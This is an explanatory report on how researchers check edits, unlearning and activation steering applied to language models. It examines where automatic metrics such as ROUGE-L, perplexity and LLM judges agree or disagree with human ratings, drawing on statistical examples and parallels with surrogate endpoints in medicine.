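# Automatic Metrics and Human Judgment in Evaluating Changes to Language Model Behavior

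## Changing a model's behavior and checking the result

A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine which token comes next. Developers often want to change something after training, such as an outdated fact, a private address that the model can recite, or a habit of answering at too great a length. Retraining from scratch is usually far too expensive, so researchers have developed smaller interventions that modify a finished model, or the computation inside it, to change one chosen behavior. They then have to check whether the intervention worked and whether it damaged anything else. Most studies use automatic scores for this because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect.

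A score that measures only topic can rate broken text above well-formed text. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) pushed a small model toward the concept "carrot" and gave it open-ended requests such as "Tell a story." One output began "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" and kept repeating that sentence. They measured topic by computing a text's similarity to the word "carrot". A similar piece of repetition ("Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot") scored 0.600, although a reader would call it broken, while two well-formed sentences about the carrot plant and its vitamin content scored 0.542.

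### Editing, unlearning and steering

Model editing replaces one fact in a model with another. For example, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, change the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. Researchers often test with false facts because an unedited model would hardly ever put the tower in Rome, so if the edited model does, the edit is almost certainly the reason. Many methods look for the layer of the network that most strongly determines the answer, then change a small part of its parameters. Others add new parameters beside the old ones, or keep the new fact in an external store and look it up when a question requires it. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, set out four conditions for a successful edit. The model must give the new answer to the prompt used for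 the edit (reliability) and to paraphrases of that prompt (generalization). It must answer unrelated questions as it did before (locality), and it must use the new fact in further reasoning, for instance when a question states the relation in reverse (portability). Ren, Song and colleagues also check that the model can still do mathematics.

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a model, usually for reasons of privacy, copyright or safety. Researchers define the task with a forget set of examples whose influence should disappear and a retain set of examples whose influence should stay. A common method reverses ordinary training on the forget set, which makes the unwanted answers less probable, and continues ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. Other methods train the model to refuse. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides a controlled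 test with 200 invented authors, each with twenty questions and answers. A model first learns about all of them, then has to forget 2, 10 or 20 while keeping the rest. Because the authors appear nowhere else, the researchers know exactly where the model's information came from.

For unlearning to count as successful, *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) requires that answers to forget-set prompts move well away from the unwanted ones, including for paraphrases the method never trained on. Answers on the retain set should stay close to the reference answers, and the procedure should need less computing than retraining without the data.

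Activation steering does not change a model's parameters. As the model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. To steer a behavior, researchers typically collect activations from examples that show it and from examples that lack it, average each group and take the difference. They multiply this difference, called a direction, by an adjustable strength and add it to the activations while the model writes. The carrot sentence came from a related technique that transforms the activations instead of adding a fixed direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) gives concision, refusal and helpfulness as typical targets. Steering succeeds if the behavior becomes more or less frequent, as intended, and the text stays readable and still responds to the request.

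Studies often include two more familiar interventions for comparison. Prompting places an instruction before the request, and fine-tuning continues training the model on a small set of examples.

### What a check has to cover

An intervention's target effect is the change it is meant to produce, and every other change is a side effect. Telling the two apart takes some thought. After editing models to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, Rosati and colleagues ask them to write about both the tower and the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where it stands. An article about the park should still place it in Paris but should not contradict the tower's new location. Unlearning raises the same difficulty. *To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of J.K. Rowling: a model should lose the information about where she lives but keep the information about her best-known work. A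 method that removes everything about her achieves the target effect but fails because it also removes information the model should keep.

The easiest thing to test is whether the target effect occurred at all. Researchers ask the edited model where the tower is, ask the unlearned model a question from the forget set, or count how often the steered model's outputs express the concept.

Showing that the effect holds when the wording changes is much harder. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) give an edit whose prompt asks to whom the photographer Grete Stern was married, with Horacio Coppola as the new answer. Their test then asks who her spouse was. Any person would recognize this as the same question, but a model may answer it differently. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) use a wider range of questions to test whether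 a model has forgotten facts about the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster. They ask how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and, without naming the shuttle, how far into its flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Each question comes in fifteen variants, and the researchers count a fact as forgotten only if none of them brings it out. When a fact resurfaces under a new phrasing, they call it under-forgetting.

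Many editing tests check only the few tokens that follow a short prompt, although people use language models to write whole paragraphs. Rosati and colleagues instead request an article about the tower that must mention its city, country and architect. In an article, the model can contradict itself by saying Rome in one sentence and Paris in another. Yang and colleagues object to teacher forcing, another practice in editing research, in which researchers feed the model the correct answer token by token during the test. The model then always continues from the correct answer instead of its own, so an early mistake cannot affect the later tokens as it would in ordinary use. Cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer also hides any later errors.

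The training may also have changed other behavior, and there is no natural limit to what could be checked. Maini and colleagues test the model on the other invented authors, then real authors, then general facts about the world, to see how far the damage spreads from the forget set. Peleg and colleagues also vary the form of the question. One item copies the pattern of a forget question with unrelated content (how many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100 meters?). Another uses a word from the forgotten topic in a different sense, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, an ocean trench. A third is a spelling puzzle about which letter in the word "Challenger" is the first to appear a second time. The original model correctly answers L. When the unlearning data came from an older dataset in which the word appeared only among the things to forget, five of six unlearning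 methods left the model giving a wrong answer or gibberish. Peleg and colleagues call this kind of damage over-forgetting.

Steering can also have side effects unrelated to a model's knowledge. The model may become less fluent, meaning its text is less natural and well formed, or it may ignore the request, refuse harmless questions or accept harmful ones. Ong and colleagues mention that a model steered to be concise can also seem less expert, which few people would think to test for. Because researchers can find only the side effects they look for, Ong and colleagues score each output on 67 behaviors, regardless of which one they are steering.

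These questions need separate answers because a model can do perfectly on one and fail another. *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the extreme example of a model that answers every prompt with gibberish. Its overlap with the forgotten answers will be close to zero, which looks like ideal forgetting, but the model is useless. With steering, the balance also depends on the settings. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) treats the layer and strength of the intervention as a joint choice because both the gain in the intended behavior and the loss of other capabilities can vary sharply with them. Some studies combine all the results into one composite score, which has its own problems.

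Whatever a study measures, it compares the changed model with the unchanged model on the same prompts, because the changed model's score alone does not show how much of the result is due to the intervention. SteerScope, the set of steering tests in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), reports each side effect as the difference between the steered and the unsteered model. Rosati and colleagues include a "no edit" control, in which the original model does the same article-writing task.

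An evaluation that doesn't compare the edited model with the original can report damage that the edit didn't cause. Editing studies often measure locality against a fixed answer key, which assumes that the original model knew every answer. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 questions from one widely used locality test, and its responses agreed with the key only about a third of the time. If such a model gives the same wrong answer before and after an edit, that answer is scored as a failure even though the edit didn't change it. Liu and colleagues argue for measuring the difference in behavior directly, without a key.

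*SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning, defines the ideal result as a model retrained without the forget set, the data to be unlearned. Researchers can train that model for comparison in a controlled test like TOFU. They mostly cannot do so for a commercial model, so the unchanged model remains the practical standard for everything that should have stayed the same.

### The kinds of score and what they cost

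Scores that compare words need almost no computation, the least of any kind of score, but someone has to supply a reference answer or a list of words. Overlap metrics measure how much of the reference answer reappears in the output, and ROUGE-L is the most common of these in unlearning. Keyword tests check the output for a particular name or phrase.

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Researchers use it as a stand-in for fluency, assuming that well-formed text should be predictable. Computing it takes one pass of a model over each finished text and requires no reference answer.

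Classifiers are models, usually small ones, trained to sort texts into categories such as toxic and harmless. The similarity measure from the carrot example also uses a small model, which turns the text and the word "carrot" into lists of numbers. The score is how closely the two lists align. Like word overlap and perplexity, both methods take little compute to run on thousands of outputs, though a classifier first needs labeled examples to learn from.

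An LLM judge is a large language model that receives an output and a written rubric and returns a rating. In SteerScope, for example, the judge gives 0, 1 or 2 points for no, partial or clear expression of the target concept. Judges can assess qualities that are hard to capture by counting, such as whether a text answers the request, but each rating requires running a large model. The amount of computation depends partly on how researchers phrase the task. Macocco and colleagues asked their judge for the score before the explanation, so they could stop generation after about 10 tokens per rating instead of about 150.

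Human raters read the outputs and score them, often using the same rubric as a model judge, and they are by far the most expensive source of ratings. Macocco and colleagues rated 1,200 steered, prompted and fine-tuned outputs by hand, while their judge processed hundreds of thousands. Rosati and colleagues collected 648 ratings from eight graduate students, who each rated nine samples on nine questions, and another 7,164 from GPT-4 using the same survey. Ong and colleagues scored about 128,000 outputs per model on 67 behaviors each, which requires more than eight million scores per model, too many for a human panel to produce.

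Even automatic tests can take too much computation to run on every concept. SteerScope includes standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Its developers run the less demanding ones on all 500 of their concepts, but run the more demanding ones, such as mathematics problems, on only 50. Human ratings are scarcer still, so researchers usually collect them for a small sample, if at all, and trust automatic scores for the rest. That trust is justified only to the extent that the scores match the judgments careful human raters would give, and when they do is a central question in all of this work.

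## What it means for a metric to agree with human raters

Suppose researchers apply five steering methods to a model, run each on 60 prompts, and collect an automatic score and a human rating for each of the 300 outputs. They can compare the scores and ratings output by output, or they can average them for each method and compare the five pairs of averages. The two comparisons often give different results, so a claim that a metric "correlates with human judgment" is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison the researchers made.

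### Single outputs and averages

Item-level agreement is how well a metric matches human ratings of individual outputs. It matters when using the metric to find bad outputs in a batch. Method-level agreement is how well the metric matches human ratings after averaging over each method's outputs, and it matters for ranking methods.

*Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) gives a formula for each. With n prompts and m methods, let X hold the human ratings and Y the metric's scores, with one row per prompt and one column per method. Then:

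Item level: (1/n) × Σ C(Xᵢ, Yᵢ), summed over the prompts i

Method level: C(X̄, Ȳ)

C is any correlation coefficient, Xᵢ and Yᵢ are the m scores for prompt i, and X̄ and Ȳ are the m methods' averages. The item-level formula compares only outputs written for the same prompt. *Direct-Scoring NLG Evaluators Can Use Pairwise Comparisons Too* (2025) also defines a version that pools all the outputs into one correlation. Pooling can make a metric look better than it is. If some prompts lead every method to write badly and the metric gives those outputs low scores, the pooled correlation rises even if the metric can't separate good answers from bad ones to the same prompt. Papers use different names for these quantities, so it is safer to identify them by their formulas.

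Metrics usually agree with human raters more closely on averages than on single outputs, because random errors partly cancel. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) reports this pattern in earlier work on generated text. In tests on summaries, *References Matter* (2025) found weak or no correlation for individual outputs. Correlations between system averages were generally higher on the older of its two datasets, although many stayed weak to moderate when the metric used only one or a few reference texts. But averaging only reduces errors that vary randomly between outputs. If a metric consistently overrates one method's style, that method's average will be too high however many outputs the researchers collect.

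### What the coefficients leave out

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the relationship between two sets of scores follows a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. A constant difference in harshness doesn't affect it, so a judge that always rates one point below the human raters correlates perfectly with them. A metric that ranks every output in the same order as the raters still gets less than 1 if the relationship is curved, and a few extreme values can determine the result.

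Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and then computes Pearson's correlation on the ranks. This discards the size of the differences between scores, so a garbled output with a perplexity of 6,000 has no more influence than one with a perplexity of 60 if each is the worst in its set. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, hundreds of outputs can share a rank, which limits how high the coefficient can go.

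Kappa measures agreement between two raters who use the same categories. It equals (a − e)/(1 − e), where a is the share of outputs on which they agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close, so a 1 against a 2 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 0 against a 2. Unlike the correlations, kappa falls when one rater is harsher than the other, though it doesn't show which one. Researchers cannot apply it directly to a score such as perplexity, which shares no categories with the human scale.

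When almost every output gets the same rating, kappa can be low even though the raters nearly always agree, because chance alone would produce most of that agreement. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes AC1, a coefficient the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed in response. AC1 uses a different formula for chance agreement, which gives a smaller value as ratings concentrate in one category, so AC1 stays high where kappa falls. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered scales.

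Researchers dispute whether that is an improvement. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that for two categories the new term equals the probability that two independent raters would *disagree*. In their example, two raters each call 90% of items positive but never call the same item negative. The raters agree on 80% of items, the lowest share possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. AC2 has a similar property, so a high value can mean only that most outputs received the same rating. The common verbal labels for kappa, such as "substantial" agreement, don't carry over to either coefficient.

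The area under the ROC curve is useful when human raters label outputs as either acceptable or unacceptable. It is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen acceptable output better than a randomly chosen unacceptable one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5. The area doesn't reflect the size of the differences between scores, the cutoff someone would use in practice, or how common bad outputs are. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are garbled, a metric with an area of about 0.9 might flag 8 of them along with about 150 good outputs.

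### Noisy raters, full scales and outlying systems

Errors in human ratings limit how closely a metric can agree with them. If two raters' errors are independent, even a metric that tracked the true quality of each output perfectly would, on average, correlate with one rater's scores only at the square root of the correlation between the raters. When two raters correlate at 0.5, this limit is about 0.71. Averaging four such raters for each output raises it to about 0.89. A metric can agree with a rater better than another rater does, since it may have less random error. An item-level correlation of 0.55 could be close to the limit or far below it, and researchers need several ratings of the same outputs to know which. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (2022) lists the assumption of perfect human ratings among its limitations and suggests using agreement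 scores to measure the error.

If raters give most outputs the top score, their ratings can no longer separate an adequate text from an excellent one. This ceiling effect lowers the correlation for a metric that does separate them, even if the metric is right.

Outliers can raise or lower a correlation. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalyzed the 2019 results of an annual machine translation competition in which human annotators rated the systems' translations from 0 to 100. One metric, YiSi-2, compares the meaning of a translation with that of the source sentence. Across 22 English–German systems, its average scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the human averages. Without two systems whose human scores were far from the rest, the correlation was −0.01. YiSi-2 scores distinguished an obviously bad system but didn't help rank the others. Mathur and colleagues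 also removed two outliers from the English–Kazakh results, which lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58 for BLEU, a metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

The opposite happened with English–Russian, where YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score. Its correlation with human scores was −0.77 with that system included and 0.13 without it. Removing outliers can thus hide a metric's worst mistake, so it makes sense to report both figures. Mathur and colleagues counted a system as an outlier if its human score was more than 2.5 times a robust measure of spread away from the median. They looked only at human scores because an unusual combination of human and metric scores may be the kind of metric error they wanted to find.

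Correlations over a few systems are unstable even without outliers. BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores among the German–English systems that human raters ranked second to fifth, but the correlation was −1 among the top four, a set that differs by one system. Intervention studies often compare about four methods, and they tend to include an unmodified model or a method that badly degrades the text, either of which can act as an outlier.

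Mathur and colleagues also compared pairs of systems directly, which is closer to how researchers use a metric. Even when two systems differed by 3 to 5 BLEU points, human raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of cases. A gain of 1 or 2 points, the size most published papers reported, corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time.

### Human ratings of steered text

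In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) found weak item-level agreement on fluency but a perfect match in ranking. They developed a method that filters a steering direction to remove features the target concept shares with other concepts. They compared it with three other steering methods and an unsteered model, using ten concepts and six prompts per concept. They dropped four outputs because of technical failures in the judge, leaving 296.

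Twenty-three people each rated 17 or 18 outputs from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept. They did not know which method had produced which text. They rated fluency before seeing the instruction, and relevance before seeing the concept, so that one rating would not influence the next. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B, rated the same texts on the same scales, which come from the steering benchmark AxBench.

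| Quality | Human–judge Spearman correlation | AC2 among raters | Exact agreement among raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.548 | 0.508 | 54.8% |
| Instruction | 0.548 | 0.796 | 67.4% |
| Fluency | 0.194 | 0.780 | 71.1% |

Only 94 outputs had more than one rater, so the last two columns rest on those. The other 202 had a single rating.

Raters agreed with each other most often on fluency, the quality on which they matched the judge least. Much of their agreement with each other could be due to chance, because 77% of the outputs received the top human fluency rating of 2. Two people who gave 2s at that rate without reading the text would agree on roughly 62% to 65% of outputs, depending on how they divided the rest between 0 and 1. If the 94 outputs had a similar share of top ratings, 71.1% agreement corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.2 and an AC1 of about 0.65.

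Xenos and colleagues attribute the low fluency correlation to this ceiling. They say the judge gives lower scores than people do but does not rank the methods' fluency differently. It gave 175 of the 296 outputs a 1, while people gave 228 of them a 2, and human ratings were 0.33 points higher on average.

The many ties lower the Spearman correlation, but the judge's strictness alone does not, because only the order of the ratings counts. If the judge and the raters had agreed on the order of the outputs as fully as the published counts allow, the correlation would have been between about 0.45 and 0.55, depending on ratings that the paper doesn't break down. The actual correlation was 0.194. The ties therefore explain why it could not come near 1, but something else must explain most of the drop from about 0.5 to 0.194.

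One likely cause is noise in the human ratings, since the raters agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. Another is real disagreement between the raters and the judge. The raters were told not to mark a text down for lists, headings or other formatting, but the judge's fluency prompt had no such rule. Most outputs had only one rating, so the study cannot show how much each cause contributed.

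The evidence on ranking looks much stronger, but some of the places were easy to predict. People and the judge put all five methods in the same order, which would happen by chance once in 120 times if every order were equally likely. The ranking used a composite score, the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any one of them is zero. An unsteered model seldom mentions the target concept, so it was very likely to come last. The new method scored 1.01 from both people and the judge, well ahead of the runner-up's 0.50 and 0.66. If the first and last places were that clear, the order of the three middle methods would match by chance one time in six.

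Agreement on the composite score is also weak evidence of agreement on fluency, because large differences in how often the methods express the concept can determine the ranking. The study supports using this judge to identify a method that is far better overall, but it gives much less reason to trust the judge's fluency ratings, especially for choosing between two outputs or two similar methods.

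### Agreement on the direction of a change

Someone who has edited or steered a model usually wants to know whether its outputs got better or worse. A metric used for this needs a third kind of agreement, directional agreement, which means that when the average metric score improves after an intervention, the average human rating should improve too. Neither a high item-level correlation nor a correct ranking of methods guarantees directional agreement.

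A metric can fail to agree with human raters. Suppose raters score fluency from 0 to 2, and researchers use perplexity as their automatic metric, treating lower values as better. They collect 100 outputs before an intervention and 100 after it.

| | Outputs | Perplexity of each | Human rating of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 fluent | 12 | 2 |
| | 20 garbled | 60 | 0 |
| After | 60 fluent | 12 | 2 |
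| | 40 repetitive | 3 | 0 |

The mean human rating falls from 1.6 to 1.2 and the number of unreadable outputs doubles, even though mean perplexity improves from 21.6 to 8.4. The intervention has replaced garbled text with repetitive text, which is easier to predict once the repetition has started.

Validating the metric beforehand would not have helped. On the 100 original outputs, perplexity and human ratings have a correlation of −1, which is perfect agreement because lower perplexity is supposed to mean better text. On the 100 new outputs the correlation is +1, so the metric ranks them in exactly the opposite order from the human raters. Pooling all 200 outputs gives a correlation of about −0.30, which hides the reversal and makes the metric look weak but usable.

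A metric can rank five interventions on the same model correctly and still score all five above the original model when people prefer the original. The correlation between metric and human ratings across the interventions doesn't reveal this error, because subtracting the original model's score from each intervention's score leaves the correlation unchanged. To detect it, researchers have to collect human ratings of the original model's outputs as well.

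### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with measurements that improve while the outcome gets worse. It may take years to find out whether a drug prolongs life, so researchers often measure something quicker, called a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size. The drug corresponds to the intervention on a model, the surrogate to the automatic metric, and survival to the human rating.

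Drugs for irregular heartbeats became the standard warning that improving a measure associated with an outcome may not improve the outcome. Irregular beats were associated with cardiac death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them. A trial that began in 1987 tested whether suppressing them would prevent sudden death in people who had recently had a heart attack. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that an interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths among patients on the two drugs than among those on placebo.

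*Criteria for surrogate end points* calls this kind of result the surrogate paradox: a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three ways in which it can arise. All three have counterparts in language models:

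- The treatment may harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. Steering can make text repetitive while removing the garbling that perplexity was picking up.
- Some other factor may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, so that they move together without one causing the other. A difficult prompt can worsen both the metric and the human rating, which produces a correlation that has nothing to do with the intervention.
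- The treatment may improve the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others. An intervention could likewise lower perplexity on outputs that were already fluent and do nothing for the broken ones.

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed an early test for surrogates, which are measures that stand in for a trial's true outcome. Testing whether the treatment affects the surrogate should be a valid way to test whether it affects the true outcome. This essentially requires that once the surrogate's value is known, knowing which treatment a patient received adds no information about the outcome. For a language model, two outputs with the same metric score should have the same expected human rating, whether they came from the original model or the modified one.

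A surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes even when a treatment's effect on the surrogate says little about its effect on those outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of 12 breast cancer trials with 11,955 patients. Patients whose cancer had disappeared from the tissue by the time of surgery had less than half the rate of relapse or other serious events (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But a treatment's effect on the share of patients who reached that state explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on those events. For another surrogate, survival without disease after treatment for HER2-positive breast cancer, the corresponding figure was 85%. Buyse and colleagues call the relationship between patients' surrogate values and their outcomes individual-level surrogacy, and the relationship between treatment effects on the two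 trial-level surrogacy. Individual-level surrogacy resembles item-level agreement between a metric and human raters. Assessing trial-level surrogacy requires data on many treatments, or for language models many interventions, each with its effect on the metric and its effect on human ratings.

A surrogate can also become a worse predictor over time. Across ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on time to disease progression explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, after more treatments had become available, it explained 46%. Similarly, a metric validated on one family of interventions may fail to predict human ratings on the next.

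### The condition a metric has to meet

The medical work implies that an automatic metric can be used to judge a change only if the change does not alter how the metric relates to the human rating. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, derive the same requirement for machine translation. For each system k, let fₖ(m) be the average human rating of outputs that receive metric score m. The system's true average rating is then the average of fₖ(m) over all its outputs. Ranking systems by the metric assumes that fₖ is the same for every system and that a better score always means a better expected rating.

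In their data, this was far from true. XCOMET, the best metric in a 2023 competition, had an item-level correlation of 0.65 with expert ratings of translations from 15 Chinese–English systems, which is high for this task. The ratings are penalties for errors, so values closer to zero are better. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average rating of −5.2 for translations from the system that experts ranked first, and −10.2 for those from the system they ranked last. As a result, XCOMET underrated the best system and ranked the worst one 12th instead of 15th. If the relationship between scores and ratings can differ this much between two systems built for the same task, an intervention that changes the kinds of errors a model makes could plausibly change it too.

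The perplexity example violates the second assumption, but Prentice's criterion would not detect this. Outputs with a perplexity of 12 are fluent both before and after the intervention, and no other value occurs in both sets. A single curve therefore fits all 200 outputs, with high ratings at 12 and low ratings at 3 and 60, which formally satisfies the criterion. But nobody could have drawn that curve from the original outputs, because none of them had a perplexity near 3. The relation between the metric and the ratings has to hold for all scores that the intervention produces, including those the unmodified model never gets.

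Comparing raw average scores can mislead if the relation between scores and human ratings is curved, even if it is a single, steadily rising relation. A few outputs with extreme perplexity can dominate the mean perplexity while hardly affecting the average rating. Researchers can avoid this by converting each score into the human rating it predicts before averaging.

They can also test whether those predictions still hold. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit the relation between a cheap judge's scores and a more expensive rating on one system's outputs. For each new system, they collect a small sample of the expensive ratings and check whether the average prediction error is zero. The relation can change and still pass this check, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, but passing is enough to get the average right. They tested the method on 4,961 prompts,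 using GPT-5 instead of people for the expensive ratings. The original relation passed for a near-copy of the first system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. For a system designed to be unhelpful, it overstated the average rating by 0.31. When the check fails, Landesberg and Narayan recommend refitting the relation with ratings from the new system or not reporting an absolute score for that system.

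## Word overlap and keyword matching

ROUGE-L, the most common overlap score in unlearning, comes from a software package that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for grading automatic summaries. Researchers read a high score on the forget set as a sign that the model still has the information, and a high score on the retain set as a sign that it has kept what it should. Both readings assume that similar wording means the same fact and different wording means a different one.

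### How ROUGE-L works

ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. The words don't have to be next to each other. If the reference has m words, the output has n words and the common subsequence has L words, then:

Recall = L / m

Precision = L / n

F1 = 2L / (m + n)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In *What is ROUGE and how it works for evaluation of summaries?*, Ganesan compares the reference "the cat was under the bed" with the summary "the cat was found under the bed". All six reference words appear in order, so recall is 6/6, precision is 6/7 and F1 is 12/13, or about 0.92. The extra word lowers F1 only slightly, which seems fair. But "The capital of France is not Paris" gets the same three scores against the reference "The capital of France is Paris", because it also adds one word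 to a six-word reference.

The choice between recall and F1 matters most when the reference and the output differ in length. Suppose a model is asked who was the first person executed in the Salem witch trials, and the reference is "Bridget Bishop". The reply "The first person executed in the Salem Witch Trials was Bridget Bishop" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 2/12, which gives an F1 of 0.29. The reply "Bridget Bishop" scores 1 on all three measures. When the reference is a full sentence and the reply is short, recall falls instead. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris", the reply "Paris" has a recall of 1/6.

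*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) uses recall for TOFU, the test with invented authors, and F1 for MUSE, a test built from news articles and books, as each benchmark specifies. An intervention that only makes a model wordier could therefore look like successful forgetting on MUSE, even if every answer still contains the fact, and one that makes it terser could have the same effect on TOFU.

### Paris and Marseille

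*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller et al., 2025) gives an example of ROUGE-L ranking answers in the wrong order. The reference is "The capital of France is Paris." The three answers below each have six words, like the reference, so each answer's recall, precision and F1 are equal to one another.

| Answer | Published score | Ignoring case and punctuation | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | 4/6 = 0.67 | Yes |
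| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | 3/6 = 0.50 | Yes |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 | No |

Part of the gap is an artifact of how the software processes text. The published scores can be reproduced by counting "The" and "the" as different words, leaving the comma attached to "France,", and dropping the final full stop. The only match in the first answer is then "capital of France". In the second, no two matching words are in the right order, so the common subsequence is a single word.

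Lowercasing the text and removing punctuation raises the scores of both correct answers (third column), but the wrong answer still scores highest, so no cutoff can accept the two correct answers and reject the wrong one. The area under the ROC curve for these three outputs is 0, the worst possible value, with or without this cleaning. Researchers who compare ROUGE-L scores across papers still need to know which software produced them, because cleaning the text alone triples the second answer's score.

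The example is extreme because it is short, but in longer sentences a wrong answer can score even higher. If an answer changes only the k words that give the fact in an m-word reference, it still scores (m − k)/m. For a two-word name in a twenty-word sentence, that is 0.9. A correct answer that keeps the name but rewords the rest can easily differ by far more than two words and score lower.

### The same error on the forget set and the retain set

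ROUGE-L can give a high score to an answer that shares words with the reference but lacks the correct fact, or a low score to one that states the fact in different words. How each error affects a study's conclusion depends on which set of questions it occurs in.

| | On the forget set | On the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact in the reference's wording (high score) | Successful forgetting looks like failure | Lost knowledge looks intact |
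| Right fact in new wording (low score) | Failed forgetting looks like success | Intact knowledge looks lost |

Wrong answers often score high on ROUGE-L in TOFU, where the reference answers are mostly full sentences and only a few words state the fact. In *Revisiting the Past*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) show outputs from their own unlearning method that keep the format of the original answer but get the crucial detail wrong. The ROUGE-L scores of these outputs indicate poor forgetting. Yet a model that had never seen TOFU's invented authors would probably also repeat the wording of the question and guess at the detail. The right target for the forget set is therefore the score of such a model, which is usually above zero. A method that lowers ROUGE-L to zero overshoots this target, perhaps by destroying the model's ability to write sentences.

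Rezaei and colleagues replace the overlap score by asking GPT-4o which of several candidate answers is closest in meaning to the unlearned model's output. The candidates are the original answer, the answer from a model trained without the forget set, and several deliberately false answers. An output counts as forgotten if GPT-4o doesn't pick the original answer. A stricter score requires it to pick the answer from the model trained without the forget set. For the retain set, either that model's answer or the original one is acceptable.

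The problem is worse for TOFU questions that need only a yes or no. One asks whether the invented author Takashi Nakamura has received international recognition for his works. If the reference is "Yes, Takashi Nakamura has received international recognition for his works," replacing "Yes" with "No" reverses the answer but still gives a recall of 9/10. The correct reply "Yes" has a recall of 1/10.

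On the retain set, the errors may favor some methods over others. Many unlearning methods continue ordinary training on the retain set's reference answers, which teaches the model their exact wording. JensUn, the method Singh and colleagues propose, instead trains the model to reproduce its own earlier output on those questions. If two such models retained the same facts, the one trained on the reference answers would probably score higher on ROUGE-L.

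A low score on the forget set also doesn't show what has replaced the old answer. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, points out that low overlap cannot distinguish a proper refusal from a fluent but made-up answer. Both may count as forgetting if the goal is to remove private data, but they are very different results for someone who has to deploy the model.

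### Comparisons with human judgments

Singh and colleagues compared ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the verdicts of six people on 360 answers from unlearned models. The questions came from their own dataset of less prominent historical facts, such as details of the Salem trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. The judge received the question, the reference and the output, and answered yes or no to whether the output was correct. ROC curves showed that ROUGE-L aligned poorly with the human verdicts, while the judge aligned with them almost perfectly.

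The comparison favored the judge because the six people saw its verdict on each answer and said whether it was right, instead of labeling the answer from scratch. This makes agreement more likely, especially on doubtful answers. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) hid the verdict until its annotator had recorded a score, and its judge still matched the annotator on 98 of 100 items. The task and judge were different, but the result makes near-perfect agreement on factual questions plausible. Anchoring on the judge's verdict is a weaker explanation for ROUGE-L's poor result, because many of the labels would have to be wrong.

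The dataset's reference answers are short, which should suit an overlap score, but several can naturally be written in more than one way. The reference for when the Challenger broke apart is "73s", which shares no word with the answer "73 seconds". For the ten-word reference "United nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)", the answer "UNCLOS" is correct but has a recall of 1/10, or 0 if the software keeps the parentheses.

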